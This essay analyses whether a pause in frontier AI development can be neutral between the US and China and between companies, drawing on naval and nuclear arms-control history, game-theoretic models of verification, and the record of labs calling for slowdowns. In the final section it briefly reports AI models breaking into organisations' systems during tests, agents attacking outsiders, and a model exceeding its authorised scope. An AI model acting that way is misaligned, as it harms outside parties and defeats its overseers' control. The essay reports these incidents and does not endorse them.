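Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934), Hull accepted Japan's right to do so but expressed "genuine regret". Japanese delegates walked out of a last conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. President Franklin Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft. Without the limits, the United States could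 outbuild Japan by a wide margin.

Most of the generation that fought the Pacific war, on both sides, thought the treaties had favoured Japan. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison wrote that the US Navy would have been better prepared without them. Many Japanese concluded that their country had prospered and gained relative strength while the limits lasted. Later historians are less sure that the limits hurt the Americans, whose admirals responded by developing better carriers and submarines. These judgements came after a war that the treaties did not cause by themselves, but they fit the view that a laggard with a much smaller economy does better under a fixed ratio than in an arms race.

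### Stopping nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

Each side in the Cold War offered to stop testing nuclear weapons just after it had finished a round of tests.

| Date | Announcement | The announcer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union stops testing and asks the others to follow | It had finished a series nine days earlier |
| 22 August 1958 | The United States offers to stop for a year from 31 October | It had finished a Pacific series four days earlier, and fitted in another in Nevada by 30 October |
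| 30 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it will resume | It had a new series ready and tested on 1 September |

When the Soviet Union offered a testing halt in March 1958, the United States was about to begin its Pacific series. Accepting would have meant cancelling 35 American tests, while the Soviet Union had no tests ready to give up. Eisenhower's administration called the offer propaganda. The United States then carried out 72 tests in its two main series that year, and the Soviet Union began testing again at the end of September. Soviet officials claimed the right to one test for each American and British test since March. The last two Soviet tests came in the first days of November, after test-ban talks had opened in Geneva and the American halt had begun. The United States objected but did not resume testing.

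By then the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests and the Soviet Union just over 80, so the Soviet complaint that a halt would preserve an American advantage in experience was plausible. In April 1958 Eisenhower's own science advisers also told him that stopping after that summer's tests would leave the United States technically ahead for a few years, and that it would otherwise lose this advantage. They saw this as a reason to stop.

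Other Americans feared that the Soviet Union would catch up by cheating. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that the Soviets could test underground in secret. Instruments could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1959 American scientists calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion enough to make it look hundreds of times smaller. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on enough inspections to settle the matter, so the halt rested on two informal promises.

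Nuclear weapons research continued during the halt. Scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 secret experiments in 1960 and 1961 that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and the US government did not count them as tests. Factories could also keep making bombs. According to declassified government figures, the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961. By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 900 to roughly 2,500. The American lead in number of warheads therefore grew despite the halt in testing.

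France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government complained that a member of NATO was testing while the Soviet Union waited. Four small French tests gave the Americans little military advantage, so the complaint was weak, but it gave the Soviet government an excuse to resume testing. If American and Chinese AI developers agreed to a halt, either side could make a similar complaint about any capable developer outside it, particularly one allied with the other country.

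The Soviet Union gave only two days' notice before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The Soviets must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. The Americans responded with an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test, but they were not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

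President John Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains and that he would never again offer a halt without inspection. He also thought a free society would struggle to keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. An AI halt could raise the same problem. If one side's researchers spent the halt preparing training runs while the other side's moved to different work, the prepared side could gain several months when training resumed, regardless of the chips each side had.

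The timing of the offers is poor evidence that they were insincere, because both countries tested so often that almost any date would have suited one of them. For the same reason, it is hard to conclude much from when AI companies release their models. Governments could have removed the advantage by choosing a date far enough ahead for both countries to finish a comparable series of tests. The American offer came closer to this than the Soviet one because it gave everyone ten weeks, but the notice also led everyone to rush through tests before the freeze began.

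In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It needed few inspections, because outsiders could detect the kinds of test it banned. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing continued underground, where the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests.

### The freeze campaign of the 1980s

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. About a million people attended a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze, but the Senate did not.

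Ronald Reagan's main objection was that a freeze would lock in a lead, although this time the supposed laggard was the United States. He said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". In March 1983 he argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up and prevent the United States from modernising its ageing forces. He also expected a freeze to remove the Soviet Union's reason to negotiate real reductions.

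Forsberg and her supporters replied that the United States and the Soviet Union were already near parity, so a freeze would preserve a balance. Both sides of the debate could cite real numbers. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 long-range land-based missiles, many of them heavier than the American ones, which numbered about 1,050. The United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers, which were harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Someone who feared an attack on American land-based missiles could honestly see Soviet superiority, while someone who counted all the weapons that would survive could see parity or an American advantage.

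There is less doubt about who is ahead in AI, but the choice of measure could still change which side a freeze seemed to favour. A Chinese official could cite the large American lead in compute and call a freeze on chips a lock-in, while an American official could cite the much shorter lead in capabilities and fear that China would soon catch up.

The freeze would also have come at a bad moment for the United States in Europe. The Soviet Union had already deployed about 300 SS-20 missile launchers, many of them aimed at Western Europe. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in response, but the first were not due until late 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped the American missiles and left the Soviet ones in place. That year the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to stop deploying SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet Union, which would have had the same result.

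Reagan also suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. The Soviet Union did try to influence the campaign, but the FBI concluded that the Soviets did not control or direct it. Most of Reagan's case about the missiles depended on which weapons each side had and when the next ones were due, so it didn't need this accusation.

The two countries never froze their arsenals. The United States deployed its missiles in Europe, and a 1987 treaty then abolished the whole class on both sides. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Reagan's supporters take this as proof that he was right to build first and bargain later. They may be right, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and was much more willing to make concessions, and the freeze movement had pressed Reagan to negotiate. Nobody can say how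 the Soviet leaders of 1982 would have behaved after a freeze.

### Counting ships, explosions and models

Negotiators of the 1922 naval treaty could list every battleship by name and weight. The treaty also required each power to tell the others when it laid a ship's keel and when it finished the ship. Even so, several navies later built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and understated their weight. An AI agreement could similarly list large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips in them. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing, how good an unreleased model was, or whether a developer had found a better training method, which has no physical form to inspect.

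The laggard in battleships also had little to copy. Japan could study American designs, but it still had to pay for the steel and spend years building the ships. AI developers can copy far more from one another, so a ratio that froze each side's compute would not freeze its capabilities. The nuclear tests are a closer comparison because their valuable product was knowledge, but outsiders learned far less from a bomb test than they do from access to a rival's AI model.

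Each of these bargains involved few parties. Three naval powers settled the main terms of the 1922 treaty, and two nuclear powers could have frozen nearly all the world's warheads. An agreement between the United States and China could similarly cover most frontier AI work. But the two governments would have to enforce it on perhaps a dozen competing companies, whereas no shipyard could have ignored the 1922 treaty and launched a battleship on its own.

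The naval powers had much more time to react to a withdrawal than the parties to an AI halt would. Japan had to give two years' notice, and a battleship took about three years to build. Two years is more than three times the average American lead in AI. A developer that had kept its chips and staff could restart training within days of leaving an agreement, much as the Soviet Union restarted its nuclear tests in 1961.

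## Whether a halt can be neutral

A halt is neutral if it leaves relative positions unchanged, by a stated measure and against a stated baseline. The measure matters because the same halt can keep the American lead constant in index points but double it in months. The baseline matters even more, because two governments that agree on every measurement can still disagree about who would lose if they expect different things to happen without the halt.

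### Five measures of position

| Measure | A halt is neutral if |
|---|---|
| Rank | Nobody overtakes anybody |
| Months of lead | The laggard reaches each level of capability as long after the leader as it did before |
| Capability gap | The difference in index points stays the same |
| Compute ratio | The leader keeps the same multiple of the laggard's compute |
| Expected profit or security | Neither side expects to end up poorer or less safe than it would have been |

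Rank is the easiest measure of relative position to preserve and the least informative, because the United States would still be in first place if its lead shrank from seven months to a week.

When the pace of progress changes, a lead cannot stay the same in both months and points. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lead is worth about 8.8 points. Suppose the United States and China both slow to 7.5 points a year. If they slow down on the same day, the gap stays at 8.8 points, but China then needs 14 months to gain that many points, so its lag eventually doubles. They could instead agree that each country slows down when its models reach today's American level. China would then continue at full speed for another seven months. Its lag would stay at seven months, and the gap would halve to about 4.4 points.

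A halt that starts on the same date for everyone preserves the gap in points, while one that starts when each side reaches the same level preserves the lead in months. A Chinese official could call the first a lock-in and an American official could call the second a catch-up, and the arithmetic would support both claims.

A complete stop makes the measures differ more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two rival countries. It assumes that both stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. The trailing country starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

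| | Start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, capability gap and compute ratio | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Months since the leader was at the laggard's level | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Months a laggard would need to catch up if it secretly restarted | 12 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

After two years, the leader's advantage has grown fivefold in calendar time. But the time it would have to respond to cheating has halved, because a laggard that broke the agreement would have far more chips. The starting figure of 12 months is the AI Futures Project's guess, not a result of the model. The decline in response time is more robust, since it occurs in the model whenever the laggard does some research of its own and its compute keeps growing.

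A halt can also affect profits without changing anything technical. Suppose two companies freeze their models for a year. One earns $20 billion a year from its current model, while the other earns $1 billion and has raised money on the promise of overtaking it. The freeze preserves their rank, the gap between their models and their compute. The leader keeps earning from its model, but the laggard's investors lose the chance to overtake it that they paid for.

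In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it launch cyberattacks the other cannot stop. He adds that the United States could have the best model while China has AI working in more factories and hospitals. If he is right, security is the best measure for states, but it is also the hardest to write into a treaty, because each government has to judge for itself how safe it is, and inspectors cannot check that the way they can count chips.

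### Compared with what?

If a treaty held the American lead at seven months for several years, whether each government saw that as a gain or a loss would depend on what it thought would happen without the treaty.

| Lead the United States expects without a halt | Lead China expects without a halt | The treaty as the United States sees it | The treaty as China sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | Loses 5 months | Loses 4 months |
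| 3 months | 12 months | Gains 4 months | Gains 5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | Loses 5 months | Gains 5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | Gains 4 months | Loses 4 months |

In the first row, Americans call the treaty a gift to China, the Chinese call it containment, and both are sincere. They agree about what the treaty does and disagree only about what would happen without it, so at least one side's forecast is wrong. In the second row, each side fears losing ground without the treaty, so both would be glad to sign it.

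AI negotiators could honestly hold any of these expectations. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but this depends on Washington enforcing its controls, and the company warns that China could otherwise draw level. An American official could therefore use either baseline, depending on how much they trusted the enforcement.

One of the people behind the AI Futures Project's Plan A accepted this point in the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, after a critic doubted that China would want the deal. They replied that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one. If China were catching up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

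Safety gives both sides a reason to accept some loss. Suppose the United States would give up x months of its lead for the safety a treaty brings, and China would accept y extra months of lag for it. In the first row of the table, the United States will sign if the treaty leaves it a lead of at least 12 − x months, and China will sign if that lead is at most 3 + y months. Some lead is acceptable to both if x + y is at least 9.

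If x is 8 and y is 2, for example, both sides would accept a lead of between 4 and 5 months, but China would refuse a freeze at 7, so a treaty would have to shorten the lead to win both sides' agreement. In the second row, both sides are pessimistic and would accept any lead from 3 to 12 months, even if they saw no safety benefit.

The two governments could try to agree on a forecast first, but each has reasons to withhold its evidence. Political scientists have studied this problem in war. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, discusses the result as "mutual optimism", in which both sides expect to do well by fighting. American companies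 similarly know more than anyone else about their unreleased models. Showing these to Chinese negotiators might correct an over-optimistic forecast in Beijing, but it would also show Chinese developers what to aim for. A government that wants better terms can also pretend to be more optimistic than it is.

### Relative gains and shifting power

The demand for neutrality comes from an old argument about why states find it hard to cooperate. The political scientist Joseph Grieco, quoted in an Open University course on international relations, wrote that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because nobody else will protect them. A state that thinks this way may refuse an agreement that benefits it if the agreement benefits a rival more. The Open University's *China and the USA* concludes that states that care only about their relative position will agree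 only to changes that preserve it. Such states would reject any halt that was not neutral.

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that concern over relative gains obstructs cooperation much less among several states than between two, because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on the others. By this reasoning, the objection should be weaker among AI companies than between the United States and China, since at least four American companies are close to the frontier. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange between Grieco, Robert Powell and Snidal, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem.

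Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a state's concern for relative gains depends on its circumstances. If states would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, a rival can use a relative gain now to attack later, and cooperation breaks down. If they would lose too much, the same two states can let each other gain. For AI, this means that a lead of a few months is worth arguing over only if the leader could use it to disarm or dominate the laggard. Those who expect AI to give its owner such power have the strongest reason to insist that a halt be neutral, and they are often the people who most want one.

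A treaty that is fair when signed can still fail if power will shift later. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of war to this problem. A rising state would like to promise its rival good treatment in the future, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight now. Powell found the same mechanism where states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as strategic territory. The pace of AI development is a clear example, because a country that gave up three months of its lead in one negotiation would be in a weaker position at the next.

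Bauschard applies a similar argument to China. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead, he writes, could look to China "like a closing window". A halt that kept the lead from growing might then make the United States safer even though it gave up some months. Under Gan's assumptions, however, power also shifts during the halt, because the ability to break out grows with every shipment of chips while the visible gap stays the same. Governments that watched only the gap would miss the change.

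### Neutral between companies or between states

The same rule can be neutral in one contest and not in the other. Suppose a government rule makes every developer it covers work at half speed for a year. A, the leading American company, is two months ahead of B, a smaller American company, and seven months ahead of C, a Chinese company. To keep the arithmetic simple, C learns nothing from A or B. Leads in the table are in months of full-speed progress.

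An international version of the rule would need stricter inspection. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to demand more access for auditors than a domestic rule would require, and thinks that without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Suppose strict inspection delays A and C by another month each but delays B by another three, because B has fewer staff.

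| | Before the rule | Rule binds American companies only | Rule binds everyone, with strict inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| A's lead over C | 7 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| B's lead over C | 5 months | C leads by 1 month | 3 months |

The American rule is neutral between the two American companies, A and B, but it erases nearly all of the United States' lead over China. B falls behind C, China's best company, leaving only A ahead of it. The international rule preserves the United States' lead but doubles the gap between A and B. Washington would probably prefer the international rule, but B might well complain of lock-in.

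A government could correct this by helping B pay for inspection. But it would have to notice the problem first, and companies like A would be the most likely to be present when it negotiated with Beijing.

### What could make up for a loss

Negotiators can try to preserve a particular measure, or they can let it change and compensate whoever loses.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
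|---|---|---|
| Proportional limits | The compute ratio | The laggard stays short of compute |
| Exceptions | The position of whoever gets them | Others demand exceptions too |
| Verification | Both sides' security | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Shared safety research | Both sides' security | Capabilities may spread with it |
| Access to models | The laggard's profit and security | The leader loses some of its lead |
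| Payments | Expected profit | Someone has to pay, and later payments may never come |
| Staged restart | The capability gap after the halt | The parties must agree on every stage |

Proportional limits suit the leader, as the naval ratio of 1922 did. The AI Futures Project says its domestic proposals would also be broadly suitable for an international agreement. But in Gan's model, keeping the compute ratio the same isn't enough to protect the leader's time to respond, and the two countries would also have to stop adding chips.

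Exceptions are harder to limit, because each one changes the balance that other parties have accepted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would exempt AI built for a single purpose, such as driving cars. If Bauschard is right that China may be ahead in using AI in industry, this seemingly neutral exemption would leave China's strength alone while the treaty restricted America's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more drastic exception, in a scenario where the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two sides agree that inspectors will mostly monitor the United States, since China has too little compute to be much of a danger.

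#### Verification and its price

Verification doesn't change either side's position, but without it neither side can rely on the other remedies. Gan calculates how much verification an agreement needs. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors find out in time, the other side restarts and the cheating country gets 1.0, the same as if both had raced.

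Suppose inspectors uncover secret work at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other side has w months to respond. The inspectors then catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The expected payoff from cheating is 1 + 2.2e^(−mw), which is no better than 2.5 if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.38. With 12 months to respond, m has to be at least about 0.032, and at that rate inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time.

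Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much for inspection. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives an m of 0.056, so the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. As chips accumulate, the response time falls below this in the nineteenth month of the pause, and at least one country would then rather race than pay for the inspection it needs. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

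Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The standard of deterrence is also low, because inspectors would catch only 32 percent of cheats and a government that feared being overtaken would want much better odds. The response time matters this much only if a brief lead is useful in itself. In Gan's scenario, a laggard that cheated would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

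Inspection might be cheap. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The equipment to monitor them would cost less than $10 billion at first, and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Leaks of sensitive information may be a bigger problem than the expense. Scher and colleagues list them among the drawbacks of their own plan, and Gan's model leaves them out. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least show how much each side was willing to reveal.

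#### Sharing research and models

Gan estimates that his agreement would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if both countries also committed to the same safety research. Cooperation would become safer and so more valuable, and cheating would become less tempting. He assumes that the shared research would not improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, so some of the laggard's gain would probably reduce the leader's lead.

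The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further and would make all AI research public. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau's summary of the plan, calls this its strangest and most important part. Companies would have little reason to race for a secret advantage if they could not keep secrets. But a leader whose advantage lies in its methods would lose more than one whose advantage lies in its chips, and a laggard with few secrets would give up very little. The project therefore thinks the United States should publish everything only as part of an international deal.

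Access to models is a more targeted concession. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that China might receive the previous generation of American models. The value of this access depends on how old the models are. If China is seven months behind, the United States would lose little by sharing a model from nine months ago, and China would gain little it didn't already have. Sharing a model from three months ago would be a real concession, and the United States would lose more than half its lead if Chinese developers could learn to reproduce the model.

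Other proposals offer access to a wider group of countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on joining an agreement. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would have member states develop advanced AI together and share the results. It expects this to attract states that would otherwise have no influence on the race. These offers would matter most to countries far behind the frontier and less to China, which can build strong models by itself.

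#### Payments

Money can compensate a party without changing anyone's technical position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions giving China a direct share of the benefits of American growth. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the reverse, in which the laggard offers concessions to a leader that would otherwise stay out.

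It also argues that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might join without any concession. In a simplified calculation, an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory is worth V, and defeat or disaster is worth nothing. If racing carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, it is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × V, or 0.64V, so the leader should join if victory is worth less than about 1.56 times as much as the agreement. If the risk is 50 percent, the threshold rises to 2.5 times.

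Who should pay depends on how the two governments expect the American lead to change without a halt. If both expect it to grow to 12 months, China gains from a freeze at seven months and could compensate the United States. If both expect it to shrink to three, the United States should pay. If each expects to gain by racing, both will want compensation and neither will think it owes any.

Promises of later payment also raise Powell's commitment problem, because a country that emerged from the halt with far stronger AI could stop paying. Negotiators could reduce this risk by scheduling payments during the halt, each in exchange for a few more months of compliance. They would still have no obvious way to price a month of lead.

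*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a related penalty, under which states would restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet international standards. This would put pressure on small countries but have less effect on China or the United States, which have large markets of their own.

#### Restarting in stages

Restarting in stages limits the sudden advantage that a halt can give to whoever has accumulated the most chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines governments raising a ceiling on training compute in small steps. He found that none of the earlier arms and environmental treaties he examined set specific conditions for ending the restrictions altogether. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

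His plan would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the members could respond if an outsider began to build one. But the choice of conditions for restarting would not be neutral. Requiring both countries' models to pass a safety test would make the leader wait for the laggard, while letting each country qualify separately would allow the one with the more advanced safety programme to restart first.

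Plan A would protect the restart by letting each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. In principle the two sides would be equally exposed, but the critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying everyone's chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that such valuable and exposed targets might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

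### When the danger outweighs the loss

Scher and colleagues do not try to make their halt neutral. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and they admit that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think the halt is worth that loss. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and next to that a few months of advantage matter very little. A lead is also worth much less if the leader cannot control its AI. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever state builds it.

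The reply is that nobody can compel the United States or China to sign, and that neither will join an agreement it expects to lose from. Companies face the same obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, writing that an agreement must accommodate both countries' strategic interests and that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

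The objection and the reply are compatible, because what a government expects to lose depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. In the earlier calculation, greater fear of AI raises x and y. If each side would give up 12 months for the safety a treaty brings, even the two optimists in the first row would accept any lead from zero to 15 months, so they could stop arguing about neutrality.

Whether the two governments share the fear matters a great deal. Suppose the United States would give up nine months and China none. They could agree only on a three-month lead, which is what China expected to achieve anyway. The more frightened government would make the whole concession, so each has a reason to hide how frightened it is.

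Great danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan repeated his calculation for a race with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible and inspection cannot deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. When the risk is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less, and the agreement lasts about three days at the original cost of inspection. Halving that cost would extend it to just over five months.

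## Judging the motive behind a call

Anthropic's owners could profit from rules that kept rivals out and would also suffer if AI escaped human control. Either reason could lead the company to ask for slower progress, so the request alone does not reveal its motive. Four tests are based on how those calling for a slowdown behave.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the caller bind itself first? | That it will pay for what it asks of others | Whether it had commercial reasons to do so anyway |
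| Does its stance change with its rank? | That its opinion moves with its position | Whether new evidence of danger changed its opinion |
| Does it choose the design that suits it best when a fairer one is available? | Which advantage it would gain | Whether it chose the design for that reason |
| What does it say in private records and lobbying? | Whether its public and private positions agree | The whole truth, since leaks and lawsuits reveal only part of the record |

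A test is useful only if sincere and self-interested callers would behave differently. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If a sincere company has an 80 percent chance of delaying its next model and a self-interested one has a 40 percent chance, a delay should raise the observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50 to 67 percent. If a sincere company has a 90 percent chance of publishing an essay expressing worry and a self-interested one has an 80 percent chance, the essay should raise that confidence only to 53 percent.

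### Who slowed down first

Musk did not bind himself when he signed the pause letter in March 2023. OpenAI's lawyer later asked him in court why he had not disclosed that he was founding xAI. According to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he cited, was creating a company "in the exact same space". xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4, so he did not break the pause he had asked for. But he gave nothing up, so this test provides no evidence that he was sincere.

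Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. But from February to June it held back its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, so it had practical reasons to stop.

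The autumn delay to pretraining was more clearly voluntary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

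Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. But it points out that on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The delay did not interrupt sales, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, before it paused general releases of new frontier models.

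OpenAI has paused more often. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

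These steps were costly, but most followed incidents in which OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A company that cared only about profit might also stop training agents that attack outsiders, and might not want to sell a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that it took the faults seriously, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would slow down before something went wrong.

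The share listings make the companies' motives harder to read. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Shareholders might like slower competition because it would save money on training. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it relative to its competitors. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises of slower progress also worried some of the companies' customers.

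Altman, by contrast, called a listing "ill-advised", according to a September report, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Delaying a listing for safety's sake could be a real sacrifice. But the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation, according to an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24, *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026).

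### Rank and stance

Calls for a halt should come from laggards if the catch-up accusation is right, and from leaders if the lock-in accusation is right. The table compares six parties at three dates. October 2025 is useful because the Future of Life Institute called that month for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. None of the American companies' chief executives signed.

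| | March 2023 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | No model yet; signed the call for a six-month pause | Behind; made no call for a halt | Behind; backed Amodei's call |
| OpenAI | First; Altman did not sign | Narrowly first; made no call for a halt | Roughly level with Anthropic; backed the call and paused some training |
| Anthropic | Behind OpenAI; Amodei did not sign | Close behind OpenAI; supported a law on safety reporting | Level with OpenAI or ahead; called for pacing |
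| Google | Behind OpenAI; Hassabis did not sign | Close behind OpenAI; made no call for a halt | Behind; Hassabis backed the call |
| Meta | Behind; its chief AI scientist opposed the pause | Well behind; funded campaigns against state AI laws | Behind; rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Leading Chinese developers | Further behind; not among the pause's main backers | About seven months behind; not among the ban's main backers | Six to seven months behind; their government rejected a slowdown |

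The catch-up accusation fits Musk, who supported slower progress in 2023 and 2026 and was behind both times. But his rank never changed much, so nobody can tell whether he would have supported a slowdown if he had been ahead. The accusation fails for Anthropic and Google in 2023, because both stood to gain from the pause but neither company's head signed. It also fails for Meta and the Chinese developers, who were behind throughout.

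The lock-in accusation fits Anthropic best, since it asked for slower progress only once it was ahead. It fits OpenAI in 2026 but not in 2025, when OpenAI was narrowly first and did not ask for a halt. OpenAI's refusal to pause in 2023 counts less against the accusation, because that pause would have favoured laggards. The accusation also does not explain why Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei while they were behind.

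Meta's opposition to a halt is a problem for the catch-up accusation, but it is easy to explain selfishly. Moški svet's *Skrita igra velikih*, a Slovenian article, reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordinated slowing and continued to bet on open models. A halt could have hurt those models, and a company that can afford plenty of chips may prefer to catch up at full speed. However, Meta did slow down on its own, without asking anyone else to, when it delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

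If someone can explain both support for a halt and opposition to it as self-interest, neither is evidence of self-interest. A better test would specify the halt's design before predicting who will support it. For example, a self-interested competitor that is rich but behind should support a halt that binds only the leader and oppose one that slows everyone equally.

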